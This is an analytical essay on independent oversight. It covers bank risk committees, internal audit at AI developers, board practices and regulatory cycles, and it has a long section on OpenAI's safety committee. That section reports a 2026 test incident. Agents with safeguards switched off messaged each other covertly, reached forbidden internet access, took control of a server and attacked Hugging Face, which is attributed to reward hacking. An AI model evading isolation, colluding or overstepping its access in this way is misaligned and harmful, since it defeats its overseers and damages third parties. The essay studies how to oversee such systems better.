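At Enron, Danske and NASA, overseers learned about risks mostly from the people who had already accepted them. An independent risk function is meant to end that dependence. Its staff report to the board, and the business they assess does not set their pay or budget. For AI, they also need to read a system's logs and run their own tests without going through its managers. If reviewers who rely on managers for data catch only 20% of faults, each review in the example averts $600,000 instead of $1.8 million.

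The most detailed evidence on such functions comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they scored the strength of a bank's risk function, using six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
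- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director with financial experience sat on the board committee that oversaw risk
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined these into one index with a statistical method that gives most weight to features that tend to occur together. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank, the fall was 4.7%.

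Banks with a stronger risk function one year had lower tail risk the next. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a 5.4% fall in tail risk, or 13.2% when they compared each bank only with itself over time. Falls of that size would take tail risk from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%. Banks that scored well on the index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

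In ordinary years, however, a strong risk function did not increase share returns, so a board that judged its risk staff by the share price in those years would see no benefit from them.

A cautious bank may both avoid danger and promote its risk officer, so the results do not establish that strong risk staff made banks safer. The banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any fixed attitude, but a bank that turns cautious may cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time.

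To get round this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after 1998. The link with lower tail risk remained. But banks of similar size face similar regulators and run similar businesses, so the method cannot rule out every shared cause. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations matter and are very difficult to separate.

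### When the law demands a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of causation. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these with banks that already had them, and banks on either side of the size thresholds. Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that the officers increased it. Banks in general became less risky after the law passed, but the newly required committees and officers did not explain the drop.

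The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a committee or a risk officer made a difference. In the earlier study, every bank had a risk officer by 2008, at least under the study's broad definition, so differences in its index reflected how senior and well paid the officer was and how active and experienced the committee was. Appointing a risk officer to satisfy a regulator may do little if traders can still ignore them.

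*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, supports that reading. It found no fall in risk at banks that the law had forced to set up a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially when the members knew more about risk, but this may be because cautious banks tend to choose strong controls. In interviews, committee chairs described active monitoring, though few chairs would call their own committee passive. They also said that tasks required by regulators took up much of their time.

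A boom can also change how risk officers see their job. *The Hazards of Expert Control*, which Dobbin (2017) wrote with Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, suggests that risk officers encouraged banks to use new and untested derivatives because they had come to see their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk. According to Newswise (2017), some banks had questioned whether they needed powerful risk managers during the good years of the 1990s, and risk officers responded by presenting themselves as a source of profit. Other managers may also have become less careful once a risk officer was in place.

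JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, which all collapsed in 2023, had stand-alone risk committees. Lists of failures like these leave out the losses that committees prevented, so they are more useful for finding possible explanations than for judging whether committees work. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) reports one theory, that other directors probably defer to the committee. A Cass Business School study of 23 corporate crises, described by Management-Issues, found that a "glass ceiling" kept risk managers from tackling dangers that came from the top of the company. A board can reduce this problem by making its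 own decisions about the hiring, pay and dismissal of the head of risk.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls, including its risk function, are working. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, proposed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence set up an internal audit team that is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must now make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage severe risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets each company choose who does the assessment.

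Gomez and colleagues compare three things the auditors could examine. Tests of the model itself assess the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid longer. Audits of governance, such as who can override a decision to delay a release, are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but a company could pass one and still have a dangerous model.

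Auditors also need access to secrets that the company has good reason to protect. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access the job requires. This protects information better than giving an outside firm full access, but the head of audit still works for the company.

The argument for internal audit at AI developers rests on its long use elsewhere, and nobody has yet measured whether it makes developers safer. Internal auditors can also miss problems, as Danske's did when they gave its Estonian branch their top rating. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns that audits can create false confidence and that developers may learn to build systems that pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, who would examine the AI that companies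 use internally as well as the products they release. Regulators could assign the auditors at random so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

In the 40-deployment firm, internal auditors would check that every deployment above the threshold was reviewed, that the reviewers received the data they asked for, and that managers acted on the findings. They would not need to repeat the four reviews.

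### Meetings without managers

Directors can have good information and still keep their doubts to themselves, as Westphal and Bednar found. A private session at every board meeting, which Enron's directors did not routinely hold, could make those doubts easier to voice. The session should be routine because the chief executive would take a special one as a sign that something is wrong.

Suppose eight non-executive directors each have a 30% chance of doubting a deployment. If a director with doubts has a 10% chance of raising them in front of managers, the board has about a 22% chance of hearing any doubts. If meeting without managers raises that 10% to 50%, the board's chance rises to about 73%. The real gain would be smaller, since directors who read the same papers tend to have the same doubts.

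That estimate rests on guesses about how directors behave, and there is little evidence that such meetings prevent failures. Directors who meet alone may have little to discuss except what managers have told them, so they should invite the heads of risk and internal audit. Even when directors agree in private, they still need tested evidence, as OpenAI's outside directors discovered in 2023.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

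Another way to bring out doubts is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others did too, and that a third person either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had written the arguments in advance, and these were identical in both cases.

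The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view, whereas research had found that sincere dissent makes people consider alternatives. In 2001 Nemeth and colleagues published another experiment, in which they counted and graded people's solutions. Sincere dissenters produced better results than devil's advocates, whether or not the others knew what the advocate really believed. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

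Appointed advocates can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but worked out better assumptions than groups that used dialectic inquiry, in which people debate opposing plans. The experiment compared two kinds of organised dissent, so it does not contradict Nemeth's results.

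Before renewing a deployment, directors could ask to hear from the employee who most strongly opposed it. A board cannot order a director to disagree sincerely, but in a large company somebody probably already does. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI's board could have heard from the expert testers who were uneasy about it. If everyone agrees, the board could assign one director to look for evidence against the system and provide a budget for it, since real evidence counts whatever that director believes.

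### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, everyone assumes that the plan has failed, so the group doesn't need a dissenter. After hearing the plan, each person separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out their reasons, and the manager then revises the plan. Making criticism part of the exercise addresses both overconfidence and people's reluctance to speak up.

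Collins, in *The premortem*, traces the method's best-known figure to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, described this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but the experiment had not assessed whether the reasons were any good.

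Later tests are more encouraging. In 2010 Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a flu lockdown plan, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel judging the answers blind found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project behind the exercise.

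*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a drawback from four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less overconfident, but also led them to blame their imagined failures more on bad luck and other things outside their control. Those who did premortems did no more than other participants to improve their results. The participants were working on their own tasks, so a board judging somebody else's system might be more willing to blame the managers.

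For a board, lower confidence is useful if it leads to a check that directors would otherwise have skipped. In a premortem, directors could require each person to name at least one cause of failure within the company's control and the evidence that would reveal it. Suppose the premortem raised the share of faults a review catches at the 40-deployment firm from 60% to 65%. Each review would then reduce expected losses by another $150,000, far more than an afternoon's meeting costs.

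### Pay that the company can take back

A manager whose AI system beats its targets may collect a bonus years before a fault appears. The company can hold back part of the bonus and cancel it if the results turn out to be false (deferred pay), or pay the bonus and demand the money back (recoverable pay). Both reduce the temptation to hide problems from the board.

A manager who discovers a fault that inflates profits might receive a bonus of $2 million by hiding it, or $1.2 million by reporting it. If the company pays the bonus immediately and never reclaims it, hiding the fault gains the manager $800,000. Holding the bonus for four years and cancelling it if the fault is discovered would make hiding worthwhile, on average, only when the chance of discovery is below 40%. Deferring bonuses therefore works best alongside reviews that make discovery likely.

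The bank data give no sign that pay matters more than oversight. After allowing for other differences between banks, Ellul and Yerramilli found that tail risk was still linked to the risk function, but not to how strongly a chief executive's pay depended on the share price or its volatility. They did not test deferred pay.

Taking money back is also harder than withholding it. A company may have to sue a former employee who has spent the bonus, and a board may not want to offend a valued employee who still works there. Wells Fargo's board recovered tens of millions of dollars from former executives, but only after the scandal became public. Companies often tie recovery to having to correct their accounts. But an AI system can wrongly refuse thousands of claims without making the accounts inaccurate, so the contract would have to name that kind of harm.

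Deferring bonuses can also backfire, because a manager who finds a fault in the third year of a four-year wait has a strong reason to keep quiet for one more year. The company can weaken that temptation by letting managers who report a fault early keep part of the deferred bonus. Reviewers' pay should not depend on the profits they check.

### Cost, delay, false alarms and box-ticking

Most of the successful systems a board reviews will be sound. In the example, 98% of the deployments that set off a review are sound, and reviewers miss 40% of the faulty ones. With four reviews a year, they would find a serious fault about once every 21 years. The rule would still avert an expected $7.2 million in losses a year at an annual cost of $2 million, but a board that had paid for 15 years of clean reviews would be tempted to scrap it. If the true chance of a fault were only 0.2%, scrapping it would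 be right, and the firm could hardly tell from its own record whether the chance was 0.2% or 2%. Firms would learn much faster by pooling their review results.

False alarms also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Financier Worldwide's *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct* raised this concern about fund managers who had honestly beaten the market. If reviews feel like punishment, teams may hold back results to avoid them. To prevent this, the firm can pay for reviews centrally, tell everyone the threshold for review and treat a clean review as a credit to the team.

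The delay caused by a review may cost more than the review itself. Suppose each full review also holds back $1 million of gains. Reviewing all four deployments would then bring a net benefit of only $1.2 million a year. The firm could first run a quick $50,000 screen that sends 80% of the faulty deployments, but only a quarter of the sound ones, to full review. That would leave about one full review a year and raise the net benefit to about $4 million. Without the cost of delay, reviewing all four would be slightly better than screening first. The firm can also reduce that cost by letting a deployment keep running at its current size during a review and pausing only its expansion.

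*Risk Management the Revealing Hand* (Kaplan, 2016) rejects some people's fear that closer attention to risk will stop companies from trying anything bold. It traces this view to the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought that ignorance of future difficulties helped cautious managers take on worthwhile projects. The objection applies less to a review triggered by good results than to a strict approval process before launch, because the review happens only after a team has tried its idea and made money from it.

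The box-ticking objection is harder to answer. Egon Zehnder's *Power Steering, Not a Brake* argues that empty procedures can be worse than none, because directors who complete them "feel covered and stop asking harder questions". Egon Zehnder sells advice to boards, but the Dodd-Frank evidence also suggests that required structures can achieve very little. A $500,000 review that caught 10% of faults would avert an expected loss of only $300,000, and the board might trust the system more afterwards.

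A board can find out how good its reviewers are by having someone else plant known faults in test copies of its AI systems. If ten faults are planted, a team that catches 60% of faults has about an 83% chance of finding at least five, while a team that catches 20% has about a 3% chance. The planted faults should resemble ones that have caused real harm, and neither the reviewers nor the systems' managers should know where the faults are.

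## OpenAI's safety committee in practice

OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, has given its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to stop a model's release, even when the company's own risk rules would allow it. The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. Yet in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test, and it is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the warning signs.

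### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI set up its safety committee on May 28, 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), six months after the board crisis over Sam Altman. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts, so managers were helping to review their own work.

That September the company relaunched it as an independent committee of four directors, without Altman or the staff members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

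Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities, an internal group recommends safeguards and company leaders make the initial decision to accept or reject them. The committee oversees those decisions.

### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several that affect the committee:

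- The committee belongs to the Foundation and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the risk is below the company's own thresholds.
- In safety and security matters, the committee and the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
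- The chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- The company must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides.

Under the two-threshold rule, the mission-only duty should keep directors checking for longer, because they must count the harm to everyone, not just the company's share. They could still approve a risky release, because a delay also postpones any good the model would do.

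According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, the duty to put the mission before profit used to cover all of OpenAI's decisions and now covers only those about safety and security. In a September report, Not For Private Gain (2026) added that OpenAI had never publicly explained which decisions those are, so outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's approval right extends.

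### Two requests for delay

Kolter described the committee's record when he testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, the committee had held up a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

This is the best evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings, and Kolter gave it under oath. But he was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, why, or for how long. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. By the formula used earlier for clean records, two requests without resistance cannot rule out that managers would resist as many as 78% of such requests.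 A long delay to a flagship model just before a rival's launch would be a much harder test of the committee's authority.

Kolter was also talking about releases. The July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review before release would not have prevented it.

### The July 2026 attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated computer environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found ways to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was reward hacking, because the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

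The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the July 16 entry, which comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Took no action that kept agents from using the board in June |
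| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff linked to the evaluation and the message board | Advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
| July 4–6 | Agents' activity crashed an internal server, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes it knew about |
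| July 7 | No new signal | Resumed the evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face, unaware that its own models were responsible |
| July 19–20 | An internal alert led investigators to the agents | Connected them to the attack and began stopping the evaluations |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That is true of the July 19 alert, but it came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Willison's timeline suggests that OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

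The on-call staff had some excuse on June 27, since a test of hacking ability naturally sets off security alarms. But suppose only 1 in 200 such alarms meant a real escape, an escape would cost $50 million, and pausing the test to investigate would cost $100,000. If pausing prevented the harm, it would avert an expected loss of $250,000, or 2.5 times the cost of the pause.

The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend. By then investigators knew somebody had taken control of a company server. They fixed the faults they had found and carried on, much as NASA's engineers repaired the O-rings and flew again. They may have thought the problem was solved, when they could have treated the incident as a near miss.

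OpenAI also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The outside investigation covered little of this decision-making. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decisions of late May, June 27 and July 5 all came earlier.

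### What the committee knew

After the attack, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. It did not say whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings, and its long account of August 26 does not mention the committee. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

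On-call staff had connected the suspicious activity to a message board on June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the server crash eight days later did not know how significant the message board was. If those leaders did not know, the safety committee, made up of part-time directors, probably did not either.

If the committee did not know about the warnings, they could not have prompted it to ask questions, so its silence about them was not a lapse of scrutiny. It was a lapse if the committee knew and let the tests continue without asking for evidence. The committee could also have asked beforehand which tests were running without monitoring, since its authority covers the development of models as well as their release, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did.

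The 2025 conditions entitle Kolter to whatever managers regularly share with the company's board, and to anything more they tell that board about AI safety. But if managers do not tell the board something, the conditions do not entitle him to hear it from anyone else.

A preset trigger could close this gap. For example, a rule could require OpenAI to tell the committee within a day whenever agents escaped a test environment or somebody took control of a company system. Under that rule, the committee would have learned of the July 5 discovery about five days before the breach of Hugging Face, and of the forbidden internet access in late May about six weeks before the breach.

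OpenAI has since adopted a policy that staff should pause an activity when the company's monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts about it, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### Who does the committee's checking

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Unless the Foundation has staff it has not announced, the committee must rely on the company's own employees to run tests and read logs.

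The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. But OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what the company must provide, so the Foundation does not have to accept a shortage of staff. But staff lent by the company would depend on it for their careers, so the Foundation would do better to hire its own. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion the Foundation said in March it planned to spend over the next year.

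Outside assessors could also help. On November 16 OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had promised such researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

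### How independent is the committee?

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI.

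The appointment met a condition of the restructuring about six weeks before the deadline. It gave the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge and no seat on the company's board, though nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

Those nine include the other three members that OpenAI named to the committee in 2024: Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, adds that he owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These ties are a reason for caution, but not evidence that he ever put them ahead of the mission.

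The Foundation has a far larger stake. It has $167 billion, which makes it the largest US charity, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that is presumably its shares in the company. If a delay cut the shares' value by 1%, the Foundation could lose up to about $1.7 billion that it might have spent on good causes. Under the mission-only duty, the committee may not protect the share price for investors' sake, but directors could persuade themselves that a richer Foundation serves the mission.

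### Authority over training

The committee's authority looks stronger than its information or staffing. However, its known interventions all concern releases, and the most dramatic halt of 2026 was to training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited two concerns, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26 and restarted on August 28.

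The pause shows that OpenAI can stop valuable work when it is worried enough. It is weaker evidence about the committee, because the company presented the pause as its own decision and did not say whether the committee had asked for it.

Not For Private Gain also criticised OpenAI for giving Astra a critical rating in September before updating its Preparedness Framework. The company had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August it had promised to make the update. The coalition thinks OpenAI was improvising safeguards that it should have settled beforehand.

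OpenAI has since proposed a stricter approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If the committee had to approve those documents, and could send its own staff to test them, it would have a regular occasion to ask questions about models the company never plans to release.

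### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has tried a different structure. In 2023 it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually elect a majority.

The trustees are therefore more independent than most of OpenAI's committee, but further from day-to-day decisions. Their main power is over who sits on the board, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt a particular model. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

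Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, after an outside supplier's mistake left them connected to the internet. Not For Private Gain considers that failure less serious than OpenAI's. The failure still suggests that independence at the top does little to prevent accidents in testing unless somebody also checks how staff run the tests.

### California's lawsuit

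On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of it for weeks, and that the company puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details.

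No court has yet tested any of this. The 80 incidents could include many minor ones, and OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The committee would need to know how serious each incident was, how many tests OpenAI had run and how quickly staff had noticed. If the committee learned of the 80 incidents only when investigators did, that would be strong evidence that its information was inadequate.

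OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. A spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company also says it has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to.

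### Did success cause the failure?

The public record does not establish that commercial success caused the failure. OpenAI was growing fast and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave its managers reasons to avoid delays. But the main model in the attack was not a product, and the test was meant to find out how dangerous the company's models were. Staff who kept the test running may have thought they were helping safety. Rivalry between AI companies could also have created pressure to move quickly, which a struggling company would face too.

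Better evidence would come from records of why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27, why they restarted it on July 7, and what managers told the committee in between. If those records show that someone played down the warnings to protect a launch or the share sale, the case that success was to blame would be much stronger. If they show that tired engineers thought they had fixed a faulty server, OpenAI needed a better way to pass on warnings regardless of how well its business was doing.

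## Why regulators ease off in booms and what could keep them inspecting

California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had made the company's problems public. To find such problems earlier, regulators must question companies while they are thriving, which is when financial regulators have often eased off.

### Why supervision weakens in good times

When an industry is making money for its customers and investors, few people complain to its regulator. Politicians want the growth to continue and see inspection as a threat to it. Governments also compete for business, so a bank that dislikes strict supervision in London can threaten to move to New York. A booming industry also grows faster than a public agency can hire, and may lure away the agency's best staff.

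Under the two-threshold rule, a regulator stops checking sooner because a lack of complaints makes it more confident, while political pressure and overstretched staff make each check harder to carry out.

In a boom, a regulator may ease off because voters and ministers want it to, or because it believes the industry is safe. This can happen without capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture and boom-time optimism often occur together, but they need different remedies. Stopping officials from taking jobs in the industry would reduce capture, but it would not help a regulator whose minister keeps asking for lighter regulation.

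### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks lobbying drives this pattern, which he called the "Regulatory Sine Curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). After a crash, public anger lets politicians pass strict laws. Agencies then implement the laws half-heartedly and enforce them weakly, and legislators eventually cut them back. His explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson. A few banks with a lot at stake can organise much more easily than millions of depositors and investors, so the banks win once the public loses interest.

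The Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities after the crash of 1929, lasted about half a century before regulators began to loosen it. According to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018), the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, began to erode within a few years. The act required regulators to curb bonuses that encouraged dangerous risks. They published draft rules in 2011 and again in 2016, but adopted neither. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank oversight from $50 billion to $250 billion.

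Coffee accepted that $50 billion had probably been too low. But he warned that banks between the two figures needed more supervision, because Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, had been in that range. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed just over four years after he wrote, was also in that range.

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examined ten famous crises, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash of 2008. In almost all of them, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. The loosening usually intensified in the last five years before the crisis. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fitted the pattern least, because Sweden had lifted old restrictions on its banks but its supervision did not weaken. Dagher attributes this to strong institutions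 and low corruption.

Data on staffing and budgets offer some support for the theory that regulators ease off in booms. Staffing at US financial regulators fell almost continuously from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, and the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped growing in real terms during the dot-com boom. Ireland doesn't fit, because its central bank kept increasing its spending on staff throughout the housing boom. Dagher replies that the Irish government was openly promoting light-touch regulation at the time, so staff costs are a poor measure of how closely regulators were looking. That is plausible, but it would also make the US figures weak evidence for the theory.

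Like corporate post-mortems, Dagher's study also looks only at failures. Dagher picked ten booms that ended in disaster, so the study can't show how often governments relax regulation during booms that end quietly, or how much relaxing it adds to the risk of disaster.

Dagher also doubts that lobbying is the whole explanation. If voters come to believe that finance has become safer, an honest politician who shares that belief will cut rules whose burden seems to outweigh their benefits. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which elections exaggerate swings in regulation, because competent politicians take risks with it to show voters how able they are.

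An industry that booms while the public distrusts it would help to show whether lobbying or voters' mood better explains why regulators ease off in booms. Governments will loosen the rules despite the distrust if lobbying matters more, and tighten them if voters' mood does.

### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the British government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse. By December 2011 that investment was worth about £20 billion. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had supervised the bank, then published a long account of its own mistakes, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011).

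In 2007 RBS decided to take over the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, although the only information it got from ABN AMRO was "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS did not need approval from the UK regulator, the FSA, which never formally considered whether the risk was acceptable. RBS was also short of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The FSA later estimated that, under international rules agreed after the crisis, RBS's core capital at the end of 2007 would have been about 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Those rules require a bank like RBS to have at least 9.5% in normal times.

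Politicians had often urged the FSA not to burden banks. In June 2005 its chairman, Callum McCarthy, assured the prime minister, Tony Blair, in a letter that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators applied to banks of similar size, presenting light supervision as an achievement. The FSA also admitted that being responsible for both banks' safety and their treatment of customers could draw its attention away from safety in calm periods.

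Political pressure was only part of the problem. Central banks and regulators worldwide had designed the capital rules together and thought they were sophisticated, so an FSA free from pressure would probably have applied the same rules and missed much of the danger. The FSA was also judging its own conduct, which gave it a reason to share the blame with politicians. Mark Hoban, a Conservative minister, used its findings against the Labour politicians who had been in power (*Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP*). But McCarthy wrote the 2005 letter before anyone needed an excuse, so it is good evidence of pressure.

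### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review of the failure. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, and the bank had invested much of the money in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

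Federal Reserve supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses, but took a long time to act on them.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Told the bank that its risk management still needed significant work, but rated its management "Satisfactory" |
| May 2021 | Rated management "Satisfactory" again, and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when needed) "Strong" |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity and considered a lower rating for governance, but postponed it |
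| May 2022 | Found serious faults in the board, risk management and internal audit |
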